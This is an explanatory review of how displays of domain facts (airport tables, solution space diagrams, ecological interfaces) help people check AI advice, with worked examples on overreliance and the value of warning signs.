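# Visual Displays for Checking AI Advice Against Domain Knowledge

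## What it means to check AI advice against the domain

Many computer systems now give people advice as they work, such as a likely diagnosis for a doctor, a new heading for an air traffic controller, or an airport for a pilot whose destination has closed. The person usually makes the final decision and so has to judge whether the advice is good. Designers can help by explaining how the AI system works. They can also display the situation next to the advice, so that people can check the advice against what they know about their job.

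In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested different kinds of AI support with professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots were flying an airliner from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg when, about an hour before landing, they learned that a power cut had closed Hamburg for at least the next few hours. A program on a tablet recommended Hanover. The same screen showed a map of the surrounding airports and a table listing each one's runway, its weather, the flying time to it and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Without knowing how the program worked, a pilot could judge from the table that Hanover had a usable runway and decent weather, that the plane would arrive there with enough fuel, and that Berlin had slightly worse weather but would also do.

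The program itself gives every airport $a$ a score, which is a weighted sum of subscores:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i w_i\,s_i(a)$$

Here $s_i(a)$ measures how well the airport meets criterion $i$ (enough fuel left, say), and $w_i$ sets how much that criterion counts. An airport's score drops more for falling short of a criterion than it rises for exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues tuned the formula by hand, but it has so many criteria that a pilot would struggle to work out why one airport ranked first.

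If the screen showed the weights without the table, the pilot could learn that fuel counts for more than crosswind, and might object to that. But the weights are the same for every airport on the list, so they contain no information about Hanover's runway this afternoon. More refined methods break down each result. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) works with SHAP, a widely used technique that computes how much each feature of a case contributed to the model's prediction. A SHAP chart for the diversion would show the pilot why Hanover scored well, but that would not be enough to establish whether Hanover is a good place to land.

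Such charts are also easy to misread. In one of Nuthalapati and colleagues' illustrations, a model predicts how patients' diabetes will progress, and a user concludes from a SHAP plot that blood pressure contributes to faster progression in most patients. A better plot of the same numbers shows the opposite pattern. The user also drew a conclusion about patients from a plot that describes only the model's predictions. When the researchers tested their tool online with 25 people, 44% reported that they could interpret the original charts unaided. The sample was small and the result self-reported, but the participants rated their machine-learning experience at about the middle of the scale.

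Hanover could fill up, because the closure affects every flight bound for Hamburg and many of them will divert to the same place. This happened in the real event behind the scenario. Neither the program's score nor the table includes traffic, so someone can spot this weakness only by knowing that flights bound for a closed airport divert to nearby ones. Four professional pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand raised the point without prompting.

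### Advice, knowledge and reliance

AI advice is a recommendation, prediction or alert that a person may accept, change or reject. Domain knowledge is what the person knows about the work itself, such as flight rules, physiology or credit risk. The pilots' remark about Hanover is an example. A domain display is a visualisation of the facts, limits and relations of the situation, shown with AI advice. The airport table is a simple domain display. A model explanation describes how the AI reached its output, for example through feature weights or a heat map.

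*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still use it because they have no choice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, taken from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Under it, a person overrelies only if they first decide correctly alone, then see wrong advice and change their decision to match it. The choice of definition can change a result considerably. In a hypothetical group of ten pilots who receive wrong advice, four had already chosen the same wrong airport and six had chosen a right one. Two of those six then switch to the advised airport. Six of the ten pilots overrelied under the broad definition, compared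 with two of the six who were initially correct under the strict one.

The strict count isolates the effect of the advice, but it requires people to record a decision before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure, which makes such a record possible, but a crew in a real emergency has little time for that procedure. The strict count also leaves out the four pilots who were already wrong before the advice appeared, though a good display might have helped them too.

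Both definitions depend on someone being able to say which advice was wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversions have no single right answer, and they describe overreliance as relying on AI when doing so is disadvantageous. Hanover is a poor choice in that sense, but it is not incorrect in the way a sum can be.

### Knowing what is going on

To see the trouble with Hanover, a pilot needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The standard account, which Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels. Perception means noticing the relevant facts, here that Hamburg has closed and how much fuel remains. Comprehension means understanding what those facts imply, here that every other flight into Hamburg has the same problem. Projection means anticipating what comes next, here that Hanover may have no room left when the aircraft arrives.

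Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2017), complained that researchers study what operators are aware of but seldom analyse the situation itself. Their example is an aircraft coming in to land a little too high and a little too slow. An experimenter can ask the pilot for the height and speed, get two correct answers and record good awareness. But the two errors can cancel, because the pilot can lower the nose to convert the extra height into the missing speed. A pilot who knows both numbers but doesn't see this has missed what matters about the situation. A domain display should therefore show how the readings relate to each other as well as the readings themselves.

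According to the same paper, one reason to have a person there is that cockpit automation typically covers only part of the situation. It may account for other traffic, for instance, but not terrain. The diversion program leaves out traffic.

People can have good awareness and still miss a bad recommendation, or catch one and still make a bad decision. A pilot might foresee the crowding at Hanover and go there anyway because the airline prefers it. Another might reject Hanover and pick somewhere worse. An experiment that measures only awareness, detection of bad recommendations, or decision quality does not show how people did on the other two.

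### Making sense of it

Situation awareness is what a person knows about a situation at a given moment. Sensemaking is the process of reaching that knowledge by fitting observations to an account of what is going on and revising the account when they do not fit. The psychologist Gary Klein introduced the data-frame theory of sensemaking in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. According to the theory, people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. A frame is any structure that explains the data, such as a diagnosis or a story about how the situation arose.

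A few striking data suggest a frame, which the person then uses to decide what to look at next. If the new data don't fit, the person can elaborate the frame by adding detail that accounts for them, question whether the frame or the observation is wrong, or replace the frame. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, notes that the theory grew out of studies of expert decision makers, who use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames and then search for evidence on each in turn.

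The Hamburg flight, with some details added, can serve as an example. The crew hear that the airport has closed, which suggests a familiar frame, an ordinary diversion to the usual alternate. This frame leads them to check Hanover's runway and weather, which are fine. The fuel figure is a bit lower than they expected, so they elaborate the frame and plan on reaching Hanover without a long wait in the air. Then they hear several other crews on the radio asking for Hanover. An ordinary diversion concerns one aircraft, so they begin to question the frame and wonder whether the requests are a coincidence. A power cut closes an airport to everybody, so they replace the frame with one in which many aircraft need somewhere to land. They now want different data, such as how much space Hanover has left, and Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig, all on the way, look better than they did.

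Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, write the cycle down formally. Let $E_t$ be the evidence at step $t$ and $\mathcal{H}_t$ the set of hypotheses, or frames, under consideration. A function $s(E_t,H)$ scores from 0 to 1 how well hypothesis $H$ explains the evidence. The search goes on as long as

$$\max_{H\in\mathcal{H}_t} s(E_t,H)<\delta,$$

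that is, as long as even the best hypothesis falls short of a threshold $\delta$. At each further step the person or the machine gathers more evidence, brings in more hypotheses, or does both.

The stopping rule can end the search on a frame that fits everything on the screen but is still wrong. "Ordinary diversion, go to Hanover" scores very well on runway, weather and fuel. If those are the only data anyone has collected, that hypothesis clears the threshold and the search ends before anyone considers traffic.

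In these terms, a recommendation is a ready-made frame. Zheng and colleagues observe that most current systems supply one, perhaps with an explanation that links it to the data. A user with a different idea then has to argue against the recommendation or give up the idea, and giving it up can mean overreliance. A domain display supplies data that people can use to test the system's frame or build their own.

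### Three views of transparency

Researchers usually discuss this under the name of transparency. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, find three views of it in the literature.

Designers who take the user-centred view begin with what users need, prefer and can absorb. In a well-known model of this type, by Chen and colleagues, the system discloses basic information, then its rationale, then the expected outcomes, following Endsley's levels. The model-centred view is common in explainable AI, where researchers use methods such as SHAP to try to make the machine's internal processes intelligible. The ecology-centred view comes from ecological interface design, an approach to display design that dates from around 1990. Designers who take this view begin with the work and its surroundings, and focus on constraints such as physical laws, which apply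 to both human and machine.

If a display shows a drone's remaining charge as a battery icon, the operator has to work out whether the drone has enough left for a proposed route. An ecological display can instead draw an ellipse on the map showing where the drone can still manoeuvre, so the operator only has to see whether the route stays inside it.

Zou and Borst combine the three views in one taxonomy, which they developed for supervising an algorithm that reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near an airport. Operational transparency shows what the system is doing, what it is for and what will probably happen. Engineering transparency shows the internal mechanism by which the algorithm searched, compared and chose. Domain transparency shows the limits that any solution has to stay within. The taxonomy's seven categories run from the surface of the system inwards.

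| Category | Kind of transparency | In the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Operational | The new path, the old path and the planned action at each waypoint |
| Purpose or intent | Operational | Reach the destination quickly and without conflicts |
| Expected outcomes | Operational | Where, when and how closely the drone will pass other aircraft |
| Domain constraints | Domain | Battery range, permitted flight area, safe separation, wind |
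| Explored solutions | Engineering | Waypoints and paths that the algorithm tried |
| Cost function and values | Engineering | The cost of each path it tried |
| Computational process | Engineering | The search itself, step by step |

A domain display falls mainly in the middle row, though it will often also include expected outcomes. MAHALO, a European research project on AI for air traffic control, had earlier made a simpler distinction between domain and agent transparency. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes the project's experiment, in which domain transparency meant "no-go" polygons that showed which flight paths nearby aircraft ruled out, and agent transparency meant additional text messages that explained the rationale for the system's solution.

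### Where the boundary blurs

Such a clean line is hard to keep. Zou and Borst themselves place domain constraints where operational and engineering transparency overlap. The drone's ellipse shows the operator where a workable path can lie, and it also explains why the algorithm searched nowhere else. (The 24 air traffic controllers and drone experts they surveyed tended to group constraints with the proposed path, away from the algorithm's inner workings.)

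The airport table has a similar ambiguity, because a highlighted cell shows both a fact and part of the program's reasoning. Yellow and red highlights mark criteria that an airport barely meets or fails. A crosswind of 16 knots is a fact about the weather, but the highlight depends on a threshold in the program, which may flag that wind after an engine failure but not on a normal flight. Pilots who had recommendations could edit the criteria, so they could at least challenge the thresholds.

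The hardest cases are model explanations that use the domain's vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues built a prototype for skin cancer diagnosis around a concept bottleneck model, a neural network that first predicts clinical concepts from an image and then derives its diagnosis from them. The screen lists features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks or a pigment network, and sorts them into evidence for and against each diagnosis. Every feature on the initial list is a prediction by the same model that proposes the diagnosis, even though the screen looks like a domain display to a dermatologist.

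One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an item on the screen would still be true with the AI switched off. The figure for fuel on board would be, and so would MAHALO's polygons if the positions of the other aircraft were right. "Streaks present" might not be true, because it is the model's reading of the image. The prototype's users can check it against the original image on the same screen, and when they correct a feature, the system revises its hypotheses. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists, so how often they would check is unknown. A dermatologist who mistakes the listed features for independent observations is comparing the model's conclusion with the model's own reading of the image, and if that reading is wrong, it will make the wrong diagnosis look well supported.

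## When a domain display can reveal a wrong recommendation

A domain display works as a check if it adds something to the advice, such as a fact that the AI system lacked (for example, the number of aircraft already heading for Hanover) or a fact that the system had but handled badly. A good check comes from a source other than the model that gave the advice, unlike the feature list in the skin cancer prototype. The problem that made the advice wrong must not have distorted the display in the same way. The person has to know what the display means, and reading it has to take less effort than deciding unaided, because otherwise people will ignore the AI or skip the check.

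A display can meet all these conditions and still lead people to worse decisions, because warnings also turn up when the advice is right.

### What a display is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a way to calculate the trade-off, which develops an approach from *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Let $R(A)$ be the payoff this person can expect from using the advice $A$ alone, and $R(A,D)$ the payoff from using the advice together with the display $D$. The value of the display is the difference:

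$$V(D\mid A)=R(A,D)-R(A)$$

A display full of relevant facts can have a value close to zero if the advice already reflects them. The value is never negative, because an ideal user would ignore a useless display. The formula therefore gives the most that anyone could gain from the display. Real users often can't tell when a display is useless, so they may gain less or do worse than they would without it.

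Suppose there are two options, one of which is right, and the advice picks the right one in 80 cases out of 100. The display sometimes shows a warning sign, such as a fuel figure that looks too low. The sign appears in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong (60%) and in 8 of the 80 where it is right (10%). Someone who takes the other option when the sign appears, and otherwise follows the advice, corrects 12 errors and introduces 8, which raises accuracy from 80% to 84%.

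If the sign instead appears in 15% of the right cases, the person corrects 12 errors and introduces 12, for no net gain. The sign is still evidence of a problem, because it is four times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong. But right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the sign appears in as many right cases as wrong ones.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of advice that is right, $h$ the share of wrong cases with the sign, and $f$ the share of right cases with it. As long as the advice is right more often than not and the sign is more common when it is wrong, the value is

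$$V=\max\{0,\;(1-p)h-pf\},$$

which is above zero only if $f<h(1-p)/p$. The table applies this to a few cases.

| Advice right | Sign in wrong cases | Sign in right cases | Accuracy if the user reverses on the sign | Value of the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 84% | 4 points |
| 80% | 60% | 15% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 74% | 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 10% | 88.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 1% | about 97% | about 2 points |

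The calculation is simpler with two options, because rejecting one means choosing the other. But a pilot who rejects Hanover still has to choose among Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig. If the person finds the right alternative half the time and the advice is 80% accurate, the sign helps only if it appears in fewer than 7.5% of the cases where the advice is right.

### Facts the advice left out

Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had watched videos and decided whether each was a deepfake, with and without predictions from a model that was about 65% accurate. The researchers also had simple facts about each video, such as whether a face flickered or whether someone in it had dark skin. Knowing about the flicker would have improved people's judgements more than the model's predictions, while knowing about dark skin would have improved the model's predictions more.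 This suggests that the model handled videos of people with dark skin badly and that knowing this fact about a video could help to correct its errors, although nobody tested whether showing people the fact would do so.

In the same data, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, but the final decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

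*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proved that an ideal user who already has the facts of the case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because software derives the explanation from that same information. In the paper's example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, four types of explanation, including SHAP, each contained much less information about the patient's condition than the case data did.

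The proof also applies to many domain displays. Software can draw the ellipse around a drone from its charge, the wind and a few other numbers. An ideal operator who already has those numbers gains nothing from the ellipse. It helps real operators who have them only by sparing them the calculation. So a display can help by supplying a new fact or by making a known one easier to use, and in the second case its benefit depends on how much effort it saves.

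Designers who have a missing fact in digital form can give it to the AI instead of only displaying it, and often they should. The airport program could include a count of diverting flights in its score, and showing the count separately would then add less. But some information, such as a radio call or the look of a patient, reaches only the person, and a display can help people use it. A map of Hamburg and the surrounding airports doesn't show how crowded they are, but it may remind an experienced pilot of what happens when a large airport closes.

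For this reason, a display's value depends on who will read it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI advice in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They compare what the advice is worth by itself with what it adds to a person's own information, and prove that the ratio can be any number from zero upwards. In one of their examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's bedside observations nor the AI's analysis can justify treatment alone, but the two together can.

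The reader also has to understand the display. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Everybody saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had relabelled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that people could see the numbers but not interpret them. One AI model used all six facts and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the first model to make the two models about equally accurate.

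The model that used the unreadable facts cut people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the other model's 6.0. Adding an ordinary SHAP explanation to the other model's estimate made almost no difference (5.9 points). When the researchers also highlighted the features where that model had something to add to people's own guesses, the reduction rose to 6.9 points. These effects are small, and the researchers built the task to produce them, but they do suggest that pointing people to the information they lack is more useful than explaining the whole prediction.

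### Whether checking is worth the effort

Before 2023, researchers ran many experiments to test whether explanations would produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In most of these experiments, explanations did not have this effect. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this is because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer.

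Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies and found only five in which the explanations let people verify the AI's advice. In all five, the explanations produced complementary performance, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 other tasks, the explanations gave people no real way to verify the advice, and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In the remaining three, the team achieved it, but also did so when people saw only the advice and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known. Four of the five tasks that allowed verification also involved answering questions, where a quoted passage can confirm the answer.

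The fifth was a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the system also draws the route, the person can check it in a few seconds by following the line. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

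One of Fok and Weld's maze variations is closer to a diversion. The AI picks one of three exits as the nearest and draws the route to it. They predict that this won't help much, because the person still has to find the other two routes to compare them. They expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit would help. They did not test either prediction, but both fit the airport table well. A pilot who saw only Hanover's runway, weather and fuel could confirm that Hanover was possible, but would need Berlin's figures to judge whether Hanover was better.

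Many professional decisions are harder to verify than the solution to a maze. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, and no display can show it. An AI system can also be wrong for a plausible reason. In Fok and Weld's illustration, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise at the start. A reader who looks only at the highlights will miss the final verdict that the film was terrible.

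Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the role of effort directly. In five online studies with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it also drew its route, the line went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. In the terms of the worked example, this was a perfect sign, appearing in every wrong case and no right one, but whether people used it depended on effort.

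In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where solving the puzzle unaided took the most work, but made no measurable difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. The second study replaced the drawn line with the same route in words, such as "left, up, right". People followed wrong suggestions more often with the words than with the line, and in an exploratory analysis the words were no better than a suggestion alone.

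In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error hard to miss. None of the 15 people in that group followed a wrong suggestion. In another study, raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to fifty also reduced overreliance. Whether people check therefore depends on what they stand to gain as well as on how hard checking is.

These results are good evidence for a claim behind ecological displays, that the same information can be useful or useless depending on how designers draw it. They are weaker evidence about professional work, because interpreting a low fuel figure takes knowledge that recognising a wall does not, and few wrong recommendations are as easy to see as a line through a wall.

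*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when the two disagree, and that experts in high-stakes jobs spend so much time resolving these disagreements that some stop using the advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes the effort of checking in a simulation where each user can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. In this model, collective overreliance is a gradual shift across the population from verifying answers to accepting them.

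People may stop checking too early even if they are perfectly rational. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who receives advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. In its example, a patient may be at low risk and benefit slightly from treatment, be severely ill and benefit a lot, or be unsuited to the treatment and suffer serious harm. Without advice, the doctor finds it worth ordering tests before deciding. Some advice shifts the doctor's beliefs just far enough that the tests no longer seem worth the effort. The doctor then saves effort but makes worse treatment decisions, on average, than without the AI.

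Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen with only two possible states of the world, so it can't happen in the two-option example above. It can happen with three states, and with four or more, advice can also draw attention away from the most important distinction and towards a less important one.

### When the display shares the fault

A wrong aircraft position, for example, can shift both a recommended heading and the picture of the surrounding traffic by the same amount. The display then matches the advice because both rest on the same mistake. Suppose the advice is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and the warning sign appears in 10% of cases whether the advice is right or wrong. A person who reverses the advice whenever the sign appears corrects 2 errors and introduces 8. The best policy is to ignore the sign, so the display does not improve decisions.

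Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose that 8 of the AI's 20 errors come from data that the display also uses, and that the sign appears in only 10% of those 8 but still in 60% of the other 12. On average, the sign then appears in 8 wrong cases and 8 right ones. The display's four-point gain disappears, even though most of the AI's errors have nothing to do with the shared data.

Real users can do worse than an ideal user who ignores the display, because agreement between the display and the advice reassures them. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the tendency to treat two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. If advice is right 80% of the time, the odds in its favour are four to one. When a display repeats the same data and seems to support the advice, a user who counts it as a second, equally good source puts the odds at sixteen to one, or 94%,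 although the true figure is still 80%.

Now the warning sign from the first example appears. It is six times as common when the advice is wrong, so the odds in favour of the advice should fall from 4:1 to 2:3, and the user should reverse the decision. The overconfident user's odds fall from 16:1 to about 8:3, so this user still follows the advice because reassurance from another part of the screen has outweighed the warning.

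In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm from double-counting depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the AI helps even someone who double-counts. With moderate overlap, the AI makes the person's decisions worse unless it is accurate enough to make up for the double-counting. With a lot of overlap, the person is better off without the advice, and eventually the AI does better alone.

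### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced a rare test with professionals and real cases. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child very likely to end up in care, it marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

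The county later found that some of the database queries behind the score had wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those the tool should have produced, in a dataset of 11,802 referrals.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken cases, the difference between correctly and mistakenly marked cases was larger than this gap. Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except among the very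 highest scores.

The staff's decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests they did not simply ignore it. Among cases that deserved the mandatory mark, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The later investigations also supported their judgement. Within the same band of displayed scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

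De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could still hear the allegations and look up the original records. The erroneous zeros had affected the score but not the records. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records.

The study can't prove this explanation because it didn't randomly assign which staff had access to the records. It also measures errors against what the tool should have calculated, which may itself have been a poor estimate of the danger to a child. Staff had to search for the records in a database, so the study provides evidence about independent information rather than how to display it. The researchers wondered whether showing the tool's inputs beside the score would have helped. Staff might have noticed the zeros, but they might also have trusted the convenient summary and stopped opening the original records.

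*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county. The trial covered 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided whom to investigate. All the teams had the family's records, and for a random set of families they could also consult a risk score. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations.

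The result measures the quality of decisions. It does not show whether teams caught wrong scores, because the trial included no deliberate errors and varied the advice rather than the records. The score drew on past records that the teams could already read, so an ideal team would have learned nothing from it, but real teams have only a few minutes for each family. Their notes suggest that teams with the score spent less effort searching the family's history and more on what had changed, which the score did not cover. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

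### When the advice is nearly always right

As AI systems improve, a display has fewer errors to reveal. Suppose the advice is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, so even a perfect display could add only five percentage points of accuracy. Suppose also that the warning sign still appears in 60% of wrong cases and 10% of right ones. A person who reverses the advice whenever the sign appears corrects 30 errors and introduces 95, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. Reversing would now improve accuracy only if the sign appeared in fewer than about 3.2% of right cases.

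This has quickly become a practical question in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft AI system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%. Park Jeong-min's report for iNews24 (2026) relays the criticism that cases as hard as the journal's usually go to specialists or teams, none of whom took part. The study was a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish effects on patients.

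The physicians' results in that comparison suggest how hard it would be for them to check the AI's advice, although they were not doing so there. Suppose a physician sees a warning sign in 60% of the difficult cases where the AI is wrong. After rejecting the AI's diagnosis, the physician still has to find a better one. If the physician manages that 36% of the time, the sign is useful only when it appears in fewer than about 4.4% of the cases where the AI is right. The real limit is probably lower, because the cases the AI gets wrong may well be harder than average for the physician too.

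People already reject good advice too often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several types of data, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Some participants also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data, an explanation in plain language, or both. Participants who saw both additions relied on the AI appropriately more often (66.9% of the time, against 61.8% with the overall advice alone), but only because they accepted more of its advice. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Neither addition was a domain display, so the experiment did not test whether showing the facts of the case would have helped.

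Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually outperform a person using it. Chen and colleagues show that in settings where advice can do harm, making the advice more informative can worsen decisions before improving them.

The calculation changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Landing at an airport with no room may be far worse than flying a little further than necessary. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, then even when 95% of the advice is right, rejecting it whenever the sign appears reduces the expected harm, as long as the sign appears in fewer than about 32% of the cases where the advice is right.

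People can also respond to a warning by checking further instead of reversing the decision. In the 1,000 cases above, the warning appears 125 times, and 30 of those are real errors. Reversing all 125 would be a mistake, because the other 95 recommendations are correct. But if the person can phone Hanover, order another test or ask a colleague, and this shows whether the recommendation is right, then 125 extra checks raise accuracy from 95% to 98%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much money and effort a check takes and whether there is time for one.

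## Choosing what to show: from the rules of the work to a picture

The airport table in the Hamburg scenario left out the other diverting aircraft. Its designers might have filled this gap by asking pilots, but pilots can overlook things too. Designers could also list possible emergencies and work out what a crew would need to know in each. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, objected that no such list can cover unforeseen emergencies, which cause most life-threatening accidents.

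The objection grew out of research into nuclear safety at Risø, a Danish national laboratory. Researchers there had reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents, and found that people made the critical errors in unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen. In routine work, experienced operators could often make up for a poor display.

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed starting from the constraints of the work, including the relations that hold whenever a system is running properly. In a water tank, for example, the level rises when more water flows in than out. If the gauges show more water flowing in than out but the level is falling, an operator can tell that something is wrong, even without ever having seen a leak. The operator needs all three readings to do this, because if the display leaves out the outflow, a falling level might only mean that somebody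 has opened the outlet.

The same reasoning applies to AI advice. A heading that brings two aircraft too close together is wrong whatever caused the error, so a controller who can see which headings are safe does not have to guess how the AI might fail.

Designers of an ecological interface first describe the work domain without assuming who will do the work or how. They then look for a way to draw the constraints they have found.

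### Five levels, from purpose to position

The description takes the form of an abstraction hierarchy. Each level covers the whole system in different terms, from what it is for down to where its parts are. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, set out a hierarchy for pilots who have to keep clear of other traffic themselves. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, use an adapted version for air traffic controllers, who look after many aircraft at once. In simplified form, the five levels are:

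| Level | What it describes | In air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Safe, productive and efficient flights |
| Abstract function | The laws and principles behind it | Separation between aircraft; their motion over the ground and relative to each other |
| Generalised function | The processes that put those principles into effect | Turning, changing speed, flying to a waypoint |
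| Physical function | The components and what they can do | Aircraft with their speed limits and turning performance |
| Physical form | Where things are and what state they are in | Each aircraft's position, heading and speed |

Moving up a level explains why something is done, and moving down explains how. A change of heading, for example, belongs to the middle level. The reason why an aircraft turns is to alter its motion relative to another aircraft, which keeps the two apart and so makes the flight safe. How it turns is by using its engines and control surfaces, within the limits of its performance, starting from its present position and speed.

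Designers call these connections means-ends links. A single action can serve one end and harm another, as when a turn that keeps two aircraft apart also lengthens the route. The links also narrow a search. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, a repairer who finds that a television's power supply has failed can ignore every component unrelated to it.

Conventional displays tend to leave out the middle of the hierarchy. Mulder and colleagues describe systems that warn pilots about nearby traffic and suggest a way to avoid it. The pilots know what the system is for, see the other aircraft on a screen and have controls for changing course. The reasoning about relative motion and manoeuvres that connects the purpose to the controls happens inside the software, so pilots can follow a suggestion but can't easily see why it would be safe.

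### Why use a picture?

Vicente and Rasmussen preferred to show the missing levels as a picture rather than as numbers or text, because people perceive quickly and with little effort, while step-by-step reasoning is slow and prone to mistakes. They cited an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. The people who calculated were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some were wildly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen warned against generalising from such results. They advised letting people see the answer where the work allows it, and otherwise giving them enough information to reason it out.

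They turned this into three principles. People should be able to act directly on what they see, for instance by dragging a line that represents an aircraft's heading and speed. Each visual cue should always stand for the same constraint. The display should also include the whole hierarchy, so people can think through an unfamiliar problem.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates the need for consistent cues. Operators used the water level in one vessel, the pressuriser, to judge how much water was in the reactor's cooling system. The level was usually a valid guide, but not once water in the system began to boil. The operators concluded that the vessel held a great deal of water when it was mainly full of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should have shown the operators directly that the system had reached boiling conditions.

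### Building the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram applies these ideas to aircraft. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed it first for pilots and then for controllers. It shows which combinations of heading and speed would bring a chosen aircraft into conflict with others.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour). Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles to the north-east, at the same altitude, and is flying west at 450 knots. If neither changes course, they will collide in a little under four minutes.

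The construction starts with a protected zone around B. Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the zone is shaped like a puck. The basic diagram covers only the horizontal plane, where the zone is a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles.

Next comes A's velocity relative to B:

$$\vec v_{\text{rel}}=\vec v_A-\vec v_B$$

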